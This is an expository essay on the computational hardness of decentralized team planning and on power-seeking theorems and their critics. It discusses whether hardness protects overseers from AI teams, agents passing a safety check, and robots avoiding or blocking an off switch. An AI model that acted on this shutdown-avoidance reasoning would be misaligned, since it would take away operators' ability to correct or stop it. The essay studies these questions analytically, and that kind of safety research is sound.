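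A two-by-two board shows why it matters that the agents can't communicate. Suppose each tile is white or black, and the top left tile must be white. When two tiles are side by side, the left one must be white and the right one black. When one tile is above another, both must be white. The board can't be filled under these rules, because the top right tile would have to be black for its row and white for its column.

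Two agents that don't communicate can still do fairly well by answering "white" for cells in the left column and "black" for cells in the right. They fail only if agent 1 has the top right cell and agent 2 has the bottom right, which is one of 16 equally likely pairs. Their expected reward is −0.0625, and no joint policy does better.

If the agents can tell each other their cells before they answer, they can pass every time, even though the puzzle has no solution. They answer "white" and "black" when agent 1's cell is directly to the left of agent 2's, and both answer "white" otherwise. The construction therefore fails for a team that can talk, because its reward can't be used to tell whether the board has a valid filling. A central controller would also find this quiz easy, since it sees both cells and only has to look up a pair of tiles that suits them. Silent agents have to commit to an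 answer for each cell without knowing which cell the partner has.

The same effect occurs in interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a much more powerful prover. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) recalls the theorem that a verifier with one prover can check exactly the problems in PSPACE. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Babai, Fortnow and Lund that two provers are enough for NEXP, if the verifier can keep them from talking to each other. Adding a second, separated prover therefore raises the complexity from PSPACE to NEXP, as does going from a POMDP to a two-agent Dec-POMDP. Separation makes the provers' task harder because the verifier can check one prover's answers against the other's.

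### A team that jointly sees everything

The tiling quiz hides some of the state from both agents, so its difficulty might come from hidden information in general. Dec-MDPs can be used to test this, because the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. In 2000, Bernstein and colleagues proved that Dec-MDPs with at least three agents are NEXP-complete by adding to the two-agent quiz a third agent that sees the whole state but cannot affect anything. The two-agent case remained open.

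The 2002 journal version, which adds Robert Givan as an author, proves that two-agent Dec-MDPs are also NEXP-complete. In a Dec-MDP, anything the environment stores about the cells must be visible to at least one agent, so Bernstein and colleagues have it store very little and get the rest from the agents. The environment first selects one bit of each agent's position to store. It then reveals the positions, discards all the other bits, and prompts each agent for a tile. Finally, the agents must repeat their positions bit by bit, and the environment penalizes any answer that conflicts with a stored bit. Neither agent knows which of its own bits is stored, so any false report risks a penalty. The environment uses the repeated positions to determine whether the cells were equal or adjacent.

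If the agents in a Dec-MDP could pool their observations, they would have an ordinary MDP, and solving it is P-complete. Dividing the observations between two agents who can't communicate makes the problem NEXP-complete, even though their combined observations still reveal the full state.

### What is certain and what is assumed

Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different classes, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP. This would hold even if P equaled NP. Nobody has proved the corresponding statement for POMDPs, because P and PSPACE could still turn out to be equal.

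EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, meaning $2^{n^k}$ for some constant $k$, where $n$ is now the size of the input. Most theorists believe that EXP and NEXP differ. If they do, team planning takes more than exponential time in the worst case. The 2000 paper makes the stronger prediction of doubly exponential time, but the journal version claims only "super-exponential" time, which is all the conjecture supports. A running time of $2^{n^{\log n}}$, for instance, eventually exceeds $2^{n^k}$ for every $k$ but stays far below the doubly exponential $2^{2^n}$.

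The doubly exponential estimate reflects a belief that no method is much faster than trying every possible proof. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the best-known precise form of that belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The new algorithm runs in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, apart from a polynomial factor, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the research blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation, found by an internal Claude model.

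NEXP-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis, because the tiling proof translates one problem into another and requires no assumption about how fast either can be solved.

The doubly exponential estimate does change, though only slightly. Computational Complexity reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that the new algorithm speeds up the search for proofs in general. If a computer can check a proof in time $T$, it can decide whether one exists in time

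$$2^{O\left(T(\log\log T)^3/\sqrt{\log T}\right)}.$$

For a Dec-POMDP, $T$ is about $2^N$, where $N$ is polynomial in the size of the model. Trying every proof takes time $2^{O(2^N)}$, and the new method replaces the $2^N in the exponent with roughly $2^N(\log N)^3/\sqrt{N}$. The running time is still doubly exponential, and the improvement makes no difference to any problem that would fit in a computer. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the 3-SAT algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

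Some finer results did rest on the hypothesis. In 2022 Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi studied POMDPs whose observations are always at least somewhat informative about the state. They showed that a planner can find near-optimal policies for these in quasi-polynomial time, which grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$. Assuming the hypothesis, they also proved a matching lower bound. The hypothesis's refutation doesn't affect the algorithm, but it leaves the lower bound without a proof, though the bound may still be true.

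There are also quasi-polynomial algorithms for some teams that share information. In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) study teams that choose both what to do and what to tell each other. They show that this problem is intractable in general. It becomes easier if, whenever one agent's action affects what another later observes, the second agent also learns what the first one knew. Under some further conditions, their quasi-polynomial algorithms find near-optimal strategies for several kinds of team. The refutation does not invalidate these algorithms, and it leaves more room for faster ones.

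### Which teams are easier to plan for

The general result covers every Dec-POMDP, including contrived ones. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) looked for realistic restrictions that make planning easier. Their running example has two robots that move around a grid and try to meet as soon as possible. Neither can see the other, and their moves sometimes fail.

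These robots have independent transitions, because neither one's movements affect where the other ends up. Their observations are also independent, because each senses only its own location. The two locations together make up the entire state. Under these three conditions, the problem is NP-complete instead of NEXP-complete. Goldman and Zilberstein show that each robot then needs to know only its current location and the time. On a six-by-six grid with ten steps, a policy based on those two facts has at most 360 entries, while one that depended on the whole observation history might need around 100 trillion for the last step alone.

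| Team problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| General Dec-MDP or Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete |
| The general problem with goal states added | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations | NP-complete |
| Independent Dec-MDP with a single goal and equal action costs | P-complete |
| Free messages that reveal the full state | P-complete |
| Free messages that pool all observations but leave some of the state hidden | PSPACE-complete |

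Giving the team a clear goal does not make a general problem any easier. The tiling quiz is just as hard with a goal state added at the end, which the agents reach only if their tiles pass the checks. A single goal does help when the robots are independent. If there is only one meeting place and every move carries the same penalty, each robot should take its quickest route there. But if the observations together do not reveal the state, independence may not be enough to make the problem easier, and Goldman and Zilberstein leave that case open.

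If agents can communicate without penalty, the team is equivalent to a single controller. Its planning problem is an MDP if the messages reveal the full state and a POMDP if they only pool incomplete observations. When sending messages reduces the team's reward, the worst case is as hard as it is without communication, because the penalty may be so large that the best plan never sends any. A channel with a smaller penalty may still be useful, but the existence of a channel does not guarantee that planning will be easier.

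The box-pushing robots do not belong to any of the easy classes, because the large box moves only if both push. Robots that must act together to block an off switch are also outside these classes.

### Settling for nearly optimal

The tiling proof does not rule out a fast algorithm that always gets close to the optimal score, because such an algorithm might not distinguish solvable puzzles from unsolvable ones. With $n = 1{,}024$, there are about 1.1 trillion pairs of cells, and a joint policy that fails on just one of them loses less than a trillionth of a point on average. A planner with an allowed error of one billionth could not reliably detect that loss.

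In *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems: The Price of Silence* (2003), Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein represent agents as the provers in a multi-prover protocol and show that some complexity bounds remain even for approximate solutions. Goldman and Zilberstein conclude that approximating the optimal solution of a Dec-MDP is still a NEXP-level problem. Multi-prover protocols suit this purpose because even a rough estimate of the provers' best success rate is enough to tell whether a statement is true. The provers can always convince the verifier of a true statement, but if the statement is false, the verifier catches them with at least some fixed probability.

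An algorithm that guarantees a small error on every problem would therefore have to be about as powerful as an exact one. Methods without this guarantee can still find excellent policies for many problems.

### From hardness to safety

The case that hardness limits AI teams is stronger than it may look. The theorems concern what any algorithm can do, so they apply to every way of producing a joint policy, including training, and to planners far more intelligent than people. More hardware is also of limited use. For two agents with two actions and two observations each, the number of joint policies grows from about a billion at horizon 4 to 4.6 quintillion at horizon 5, so an exhaustive search would need more than four billion times as much computing to plan one step further. The hard cases also involve the kind of cooperation that would worry an overseer, in which agents act together on information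 they cannot exchange. If the argument works, preventing agents from exchanging information would offer protection even if they were not well-behaved.

The argument's weak point is the step from "some problems are hard" to "the problems that AI teams face are hard." NEXP-completeness guarantees that any fast method fails on some inputs, but it does not give an overseer a way to create such inputs or show whether they come up in ordinary work. A cipher, by comparison, is useful only if randomly generated keys are hard to break, not just a few particular keys. No theorem described here establishes comparable typical-case hardness for team planning.

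Worst-case results can overstate how hard a problem is in practice. Satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT are NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve large ones with conflict-driven clause learning, a search method that adds a constraint after each dead end to avoid repeating the same mistake. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) predicts that no version of the new 3-SAT algorithm will ever beat this method in practice. He also writes that, apart from breaking codes, it is getting difficult to name real-world problems that we could solve only if P equaled NP.

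This record may not carry over fully to teams, because the best joint policy may need exponentially many entries, while a solution to a satisfiability problem is short. But good policies can be short even when the best one is not. The box-pushing robots did well with the rule "if you arrive first, wait one step," and Seuken and Zilberstein's planner found valuable policies for the same task without searching through every possible policy. Computation on small models can test how far such solvers get.

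A harmful team would not need to be optimal either. On the unsolvable two-by-two board, silent agents pass 15 times out of 16 with a rule that fits in one sentence. If passing meant getting past a safety check, the impossibility of 16 out of 16 would hardly reassure an overseer. The hardness of approximation does not help much, because it concerns methods that must come close to the optimum on every problem. A team needs one good policy for its own task, and its designers can spend months computing that policy and then use it many times.

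The hardness results also apply to useful goals, not just harmful ones. If realistic team problems were as hard as the worst cases, teams would be bad at useful work too, and few people would deploy them. Companies are likely to deploy teams whose coordination problems are manageable, often because the agents can communicate. Some harmful plans require hardly any coordination. If one robot can block the off switch alone, finding that plan is a single-agent problem, however hard the rest of the team's task is.

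The hardness results justify doubt that a real team has found its optimal policy. This matters for theorems that assume optimal policies, but it matters less if suboptimal planning procedures also tend to produce power-seeking policies.

Missing information limits a team separately from the difficulty of planning, and sometimes more firmly. If both robots must act together to block the switch, but only one can see when to do it, more computing power will not help the other know when to act.

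## What the power-seeking theorems prove, and the objections to them

Turner and colleagues proved the original power-seeking theorems only for optimal policies, which a real team may never find. A later family of theorems does not require optimality. Both sets of theorems are about a single decision-maker and depend on a way of counting goals that can be shown in a small table.

### A robot with an off switch

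Suppose a robot can either press its own off switch, which leads to the outcome Off, or stay on and go down a corridor to one of two rooms, X or Y, where it remains for good. Its goal gives each of the three outcomes a utility, and it picks the outcome with the highest utility. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the outcomes.

| Off | X | Y | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
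| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | X |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | X |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Y |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Y |

Staying on is better for four of the six goals. The six goals form an orbit, the set of all goals obtained by reassigning one goal's rewards among the outcomes. Any three different rewards give the same count, because the highest lands on Off in a third of the goals. With 99 rooms instead of two, Off would be best for only 1% of the orbit. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) does the same count for Pac-Man, with death by ghost, a cherry and an apple as the outcomes.

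The count treats all outcomes alike. Four of the six goals also make it best to avoid X, and four make it best to avoid Y. Off differs only in its place in the sequence of choices. Pressing the switch rules out both rooms at once, while entering the corridor rules out only Off.

### How POWER is calculated

Turner and colleagues start from visit distributions. If the robot follows policy $\pi$ from state $s$, its visit distribution lists how often it can expect to be in each state, with later visits counting for less:

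$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}].$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state occupied at time $t$ and a 0 for every other state. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the state's entry in the visit distribution times its reward. So for any goal that rewards states, the set of visit distributions available from $s$ is all we need to know about what the robot can do from there.

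A state's POWER is its rescaled optimal value, averaged over goals drawn from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the robot has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

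Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A robot that has shut down gets Off's reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so Off has a POWER of 1/2. A robot in the corridor can go to whichever of the two rooms has the higher reward. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the corridor has a POWER of 2/3, and entering it seeks more POWER than pressing the switch.

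These figures depend on $\mathcal{D}$. If the only goal in $\mathcal{D}$ rewarded Off and nothing else, Off would have the highest possible POWER. Also, the action that leads to more POWER is not always the one that most goals favor. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. POWER averages how well the robot can do under each goal, so a large advantage under a few goals can outweigh a small disadvantage under many.

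### "Most" goals and copied options

Turner and colleagues compare two actions by counting the members of a goal's orbit for which each action is strictly better. "Most" goals favor an action if its count is at least as high as the other's in every orbit, so an even split qualifies. The count weights every member of the orbit equally, regardless of how likely anyone is to give a machine that goal.

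The proofs pair goals by swapping the rewards of states. Suppose that exchanging the labels of some pairs of states turns every visit distribution available after action $a'$ into one available after action $a$. The options after $a$ then "contain a copy" of the options after $a'$. If a goal makes $a'$ strictly better, exchanging its rewards in the same way produces a goal that makes $a$ strictly better. The copy is now worth what the options after $a'$ were worth before, and those options are now worth what the copy was worth before, which was less. No two goals that favor $a'$ share a partner, so at least as many goals favor $a$ as favor $a'$.

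Proposition 6.9 makes this precise for every discount factor. If the options after $a$ contain a copy of the options after $a'$, most goals make $a$ optimal at least as often as $a'$, provided the robot can reach the states that follow the two actions only by taking those actions. If $a'$ also never leads back to the starting state, $a$ tends to seek more POWER than $a'$.

Having more options when it stays on does not guarantee that most goals favor staying on. Suppose the robot reaches the room it aims for 80% of the time and ends up in the other room 20% of the time. It still has two options if it stays on and one if it shuts down. But if the three outcomes have utilities 10, 9 and 0 in some order, four of the six goals in this orbit now favor Off. These are the two where Off is worth 10 and the two where it is worth 9, since staying on is then worth at most 8 on average. The copy condition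 fails because no relabeling turns a certain outcome into an 80–20 lottery.

Timing can break the symmetry too. The robot needs one step to reach Off but two to reach a room, and the corridor has its own reward. At a discount factor of 1/2, and up to a common factor, shutting down is worth the reward of Off, while staying on is worth the average of the corridor's reward and the better room's. If rewards of 10, 9, 6 and 0 are assigned to Off, the corridor and the two rooms, shutting down is better in 14 of the 24 possible assignments. If the starting state is also included, with an additional reward of 0 to assign, shutting down is better in 64 of the 120 permutations. Proposition 6.9 would apply if shutting down also took two steps.

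Theorem 6.13 avoids the timing problem by considering a robot that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited run, so only the states it keeps visiting count. The theorem compares sets of long-run patterns, where a pattern is the share of time the robot spends in each state. If one set contains a copy of another, and the remaining patterns worth considering share no states with the patterns in either set, most goals favor the set with the copy. In the example, the set with "always X" and "always Y" contains a copy of the set with only "always Off."

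Corollary 6.14 applies this to any state where the robot could stay forever. If at least one other such state exists, robots that maximize average reward tend not to end up in the given one, though they may pass through it. A robot cannot leave a shutdown state, so robots that tend not to end up there also tend not to enter it. In Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings available. Most goals therefore favor staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

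### What the 2021 proofs assume

The proofs by Turner and colleagues need all of the following:

- The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions.
- The decision-maker always observes the current state.
- Rewards attach to states. A goal such as "stop when the operator asks" fits only if the state records what the operator asked.
- The policy is optimal for the reward. For the shutdown corollary, this means the average reward over an unlimited run.
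- The environment is symmetric enough for one set of options to contain an exact copy of another. Irregular randomness can spoil this, as Turner and colleagues point out.
- Every permutation of a goal has the same weight.

Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they leave partial observability, suboptimal policies and sets that are only "almost similar" to future work. They caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

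### Dropping optimality

Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, $A$, to another, $B$, if some permutation turns every goal for which it favors $A$ into one for which it favors $B$. In each orbit, the procedure then favors $B$ for at least as many goals as it favors $A$ for. If there are $n$ such permutations, and no two of them ever produce the same goal, it favors $B$ for at least $n$ times as many goals. The robot example has two such permutations, one swapping the utilities of Off and X and the other swapping those of Off and Y.

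The next table shows the probability that each of four kinds of chooser stays on when the outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0. The maximizer picks the best outcome and the minimizer picks the worst. The Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to $e^{u}$, where $u$ is the outcome's utility. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

| Utility of Off | Goals in the orbit | Maximizer | Minimizer | Boltzmann chooser | Satisficer |
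|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |

Each chooser stays on with an average probability of 2/3, because a procedure that depends only on the outcomes' utilities, and not on their labels, picks each of the three outcomes equally often over the whole orbit. A procedure that ignored the goal and chose an outcome uniformly at random would also stay on with probability 2/3, and Turner and Tadepalli include random choice among their examples. So the tendency arises because staying on leads to more of the outcomes the robot can bring about, and it does not require the robot to value power or anything else.

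The robot must be able to bring those outcomes about, though. Picking an outcome at random is very different from moving at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a random destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random.

Their general results use outcome lotteries. An outcome lottery lists the probabilities with which a policy brings about each possible outcome, and the attainable set $C$ contains all the lotteries that some allowed policy can produce. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are parts of $C$, and $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$. This means that there are $n$ relabelings, each of which turns $A$ into a part of $B$ and leaves the other copies as they were. Suppose also that each relabeling, applied to all of $C$, gives back exactly $C$. Proposition A.11 then shows that at least $n$ times as many goals in each orbit favor $B$ as favor $A$, for the four choosers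 in the table and for three others:

- a chooser that picks at random among the lotteries tied for best;
- a chooser that draws $k$ lotteries at random and takes the best of them;
- a quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of the lotteries, such as the best 10%.

Theorem A.13 extends this to every procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the lotteries.

Theorem A.13 applies to a set of lotteries and doesn't refer to states, observations or agents, so the lotteries could come from a team's joint policies as well as from one robot's. But it requires that the relabelings leave the attainable set unchanged, and this condition can easily fail. Suppose a robot can only shut down, go to X, or follow a faulty signal that takes it to X or Y with equal probability. Exchanging Off and X would turn the faulty-signal lottery into a coin toss between Off and Y, which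 the robot cannot produce. If utilities of 10, 6 and 0 are assigned to Off, X and Y in all six possible orders, Off is best for three of the resulting goals, going to X for two and the faulty signal for one. Off is best more often than going to X, although each contains a copy of the other, because the faulty signal replaces X as the best option for one goal and never replaces Off.

A maximizer that compares $A$ with everything else it could do doesn't need this condition. The swapping argument then works if the rest of the attainable set contains a copy of $A$. In the faulty-signal example, Off and the two ways of staying on split the orbit three to three.

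### Learners too weak to redirect

Retargetability also depends on how capable the training method is. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items while avoiding deadly traps. They reward the agent for the items it holds at the end of an episode, and ask whether changing this reward can lead a training method to produce an agent that leaves the first room.

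A training method is retargetable if changing the rewards changes what the trained agent does. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, is not retargetable in this sense. It explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room, and rewards that it never encounters cannot affect what it learns. Suppose a better method can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. If it trains an agent to stay in the first room, the reward for the key there must be higher than the reward for the sword. Swapping the two rewards then produces an agent that goes for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a method is useful partly because it can train agents for many different tasks.

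If that is right, poor planning gives a team's overseers some protection, but less as methods improve. A team that never finds a way to block its off switch during training is like DQN in the first room. If it finds several ways, the 2022 results can be relevant even if the team isn't optimal.

Turner and Tadepalli also list cases that their results do not cover or that should cause less concern. The AI may be aligned with human interests, or its decisions may not be retargetable, or may be retargetable only over immediate actions and not over final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli also did not see how to apply their retargetability theorem to POMDPs with infinitely many states. The planner's version of a team problem has a continuous range of occupancy states, so one cannot simply apply the theorem to it state by state.

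### From staying on to catastrophe

Thorstad considers the theorems too weak to support the case for existential risk, and he distinguishes three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

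Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. An agent with several goals may decline power that would serve some of them. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

He argues that shutdown avoidance doesn't support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because it helps explain why people could not simply switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but doesn't show that an AI would try. POWER doesn't show this either, since it measures only how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to help humanity or save the whales. In an earlier version of the argument, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad made similar criticisms of a different model, in which an agent allocates resources among regions.

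Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, seeking power involves disempowering others, at least to some extent, since an agent can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot stop it. By contrast, if several friends order a pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. Tarsney leaves the exact conditions under which seeking power disempowers others to future work. He also points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be reason enough for concern.

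Thorstad is right that none of these theorems gets from "most goals favor staying on" to "most agents would disempower humanity." The pizza example only indicates where a proof might start. The weaker conclusion still matters to anyone running a team of agents, because operators need the off switch to work even if the agents would never try to disempower humanity.

### Which outcomes to count

Thorstad next objects to the counting of states itself. He imagines engineers replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless dream, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, its options contain a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorems' reasoning implies that most goals favor going there. Either the threat of power-seeking is easy to fix by telling agents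 about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are much alike and value them about equally. In the second case, he argues, counting states reveals little about shutdown either.

Suppose the robot with the off switch can also enter a Dreamland of seven rooms and stay in any of them. There are now ten final outcomes. If their utilities all differ, the best outcome is in Dreamland for 70% of an orbit, X or Y for 20%, and Off for 10%. If the seven dreams are instead given one utility, as a single outcome, the shares become 25% for Dreamland, 50% for X or Y, and 25% for Off. The shares change because the outcomes are counted differently, although the robot's abilities are the same.

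The best reply is to count only differences that a goal could plausibly depend on. In their Montezuma example, Turner and Tadepalli attach rewards to four kinds of item instead of to every possible screen, and permute only those four values. Seven dreams with the same items would then have the same reward. This answers the Dreamland objection, but someone has to choose the features before the counting starts, and the theorems don't specify how. The usefulness of a figure such as "99% of goals favor staying on" depends on that choice.

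### Counting permutations and predicting goals

The most serious objection is that the count may be no evidence of the goals AI systems will really have. Thorstad calls permuted goals "motivationally inert" because an agent acts on the values it has, whatever it would do with a shuffled version of them. The count might still matter if the agent could easily have had one of the shuffled versions. But Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't think he could easily have had the opposite preference. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more permutations that favor a crime, without making him more likely to commit one. The same may be true of an AI that learns its values from reasonably good training data.

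Alexander Turner, the lead author of both sets of theorems, has since become a critic of counting arguments. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) repeats an example about a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million such problems, and almost every function that fits the 992 gets most of the rest wrong. Judging by that count, the network should fail on new problems, but it succeeds because training does not pick at random from the functions that fit the data. Turner calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because of his two papers on power-seeking. His main target is the argument that models will become schemers without anyone training them to pursue goals. He still worries about people who turn models into agents and instruct them to carry out large projects, and many language-model teams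 fit that description.

He also objects to treating a reward function as a trained system's goal. In his view, reward mainly controls how strongly each training example changes the network, and the resulting system need not pursue reward at all. Even if most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, it therefore does not follow that most trained systems would try to avoid it.

One reply is that the 2022 theorems can apply to the training process instead of the agent. The reward function is then a setting of that process, and the question is whether changing it changes where the trained agents end up. This answers the objection about agents' goals, but it still gives every permutation of the reward function equal weight.

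Designers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that it may still be hard to specify a goal that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. Counting reward functions does not show that such goals are hard to specify. Working programs are a tiny fraction of all possible strings of text, yet programmers write them every day. The count is most informative when designers know little about which goal their system has acquired.

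Another approach counts only goals that are consistent with training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 result showing that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This brings the theory closer to trained systems, but it assumes that the agent learns a goal and that training leaves enough undetermined about new situations. *The Veto Variable* treats whether leading AI systems represent shutdown as undesirable as an open empirical question.

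The reply that depends least on counting comes from Tarsney. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. If it survives, it can usually get about the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Its attainable set then includes the lottery it would have had if it didn't survive, so survival is at least as good for every goal, without permuting anything. If the robot's corridor had a second off switch, then under average reward, entering the corridor would be at least as good as pressing the first switch for all six goals, and strictly better for four. The argument weakens if staying on has a downside, or if it matters to the goal whether the agent obeys a shutdown order or merely does nothing. An agent that values obedience could not get the same result by ignoring the order and sitting still.

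### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney sought a more general theory than the MDP theorems. His agents maximize expected utility in finite decision trees. He draws their utility functions at random from any probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no kind of goal, and gives total indifference zero probability. Under these conditions, an agent is more likely than not to prefer a position whose attainable set strictly includes that of the alternative. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is certain to prefer that position and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. If the larger set contains a relabeled copy of the smaller one but not the smaller one itself, the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with the larger set as the alternative, but not always more likely.

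But real choices usually involve trade-offs, and then it may be that neither set contains the other or a copy of it. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such randomly drawn agents will prefer. His proof compares two kinds of influence over a list of outcomes. With three outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one and get the other two with equal probability. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the rest.

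An agent that values the three outcomes at 1, 1 and 0 does better in the position that lets it rule one out. Its expected utility there is 1, compared with 0.8 in the position that lets it raise the probability of one outcome. An agent that values them at 1, 0 and 0 does better in the second position, where it gets 0.6 instead of 0.5. Rearranging the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change these results, so the first position is better for every utility function in the first agent's orbit, and the second is better for every one in the second agent's orbit. POWER gives each position a number only after someone has chosen a distribution of goals, and here that choice determines which position ranks higher.

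The ranking problem matters less when one option is close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no position is better than absolute power. Because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, near-absolute power is almost as attractive, and an agent with poor alternatives might accept large sacrifices or risks to get it. If future agents instead live among many rivals, where even the strongest cannot hope for such control and pursuing it is dangerous, Tarsney expects the general tendency toward power to be of little use for predicting their behavior.

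## Checking the theorems' assumptions for a joint policy

The later power-seeking theorems need only a set of outcome lotteries and a procedure for choosing among them. A team with a shared reward can supply both, so the theorems can cover its best joint policy. The symmetry assumption may fail, however, because a team that cannot pool its observations may lack some of the copies that the proofs rely on. In the small examples below, removing the team's radio lowers the share of goals that favor avoiding shutdown from 2/3 to 1/2 in one environment and raises it from 2/3 to 3/4 in another.

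### From joint policies to lotteries

Every joint policy $\pi$ has an outcome lottery $p_\pi$, and the team's attainable set contains the lotteries of all its joint policies. If a goal gives outcome $o$ the utility $u(o)$, the team's expected return is

$$V_u(\pi)=\sum_{o} p_\pi(o)\,u(o).$$

This is the same expected utility that Turner and Tadepalli use, and it does not depend on how many agents carry out $\pi$.

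With a finite horizon, the attainable set is finite if we count only deterministic policies. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* describes a common test problem in which two agents face two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with treasure. Each agent can listen or open either door. When both listen, each hears a noise from the left or the right, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. With three actions and two observations, each agent has $3^7=2{,}187$ deterministic policies at horizon 3. The team therefore has about 4.8 million joint policies and at most that many attainable lotteries.

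*An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) proves that leaving out randomized policies does not lower the team's best score. Finiteness matters for teams that do not optimize because Turner and Tadepalli's results for satisficers and several other decision-makers assume a finite set.

Theorem A.13, their general result for choices based on expected utilities, then applies to the team if the relabelings it uses leave the attainable set unchanged. Nobody seems to have published this application to teams. Thorstad lists three follow-ups to the 2021 paper and describes none of them as a result about teams. The nearest precedent is an unsigned web note, *POMDP definition*, which applies Theorem A.13 to a single agent that observes nothing useful in a nine-state environment. The note replaces hidden states with beliefs, so the agent's choice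 depends only on expected rewards under those beliefs. A team's choice among joint policies depends on expected rewards in the same way. The argument for teams and the worked examples below are new derivations from the published theorems.

### The assumptions one by one

| Assumption in the 2021 proofs | Status for a team's joint policy |
|---|---|
| Finitely many states and actions | Holds for a finite Dec-POMDP |
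| The decision-maker observes the state | Fails, but Theorem A.13 does not need it |
| Rewards attach to states | Holds for goals about final states; other goals need whole histories as outcomes |
| The policy is optimal | Holds for the best joint policy, not for every team |
| The run is unlimited (for the shutdown corollary) | Fails with a fixed horizon; final outcomes replace long-run patterns |
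| One set of options contains a copy of another | Needs a new check on the team's attainable set |
| Every permutation of a goal counts equally | Unchanged, and open to the same objections |

Applying the 2021 theorems directly to the planner's version of the team problem would count the wrong goals, even though the planner fully observes the occupancy state and only finitely many occupancy states can arise from a given start within a finite horizon. The theorems let every state have its own reward, but an occupancy state can be a mixture, such as a 50% chance of room X and a 50% chance of room Y. A permuted goal could then value the mixture above both rooms, which no reward function on the rooms can do. We should therefore permute utilities among the real outcomes and calculate the value of each mixture from those.

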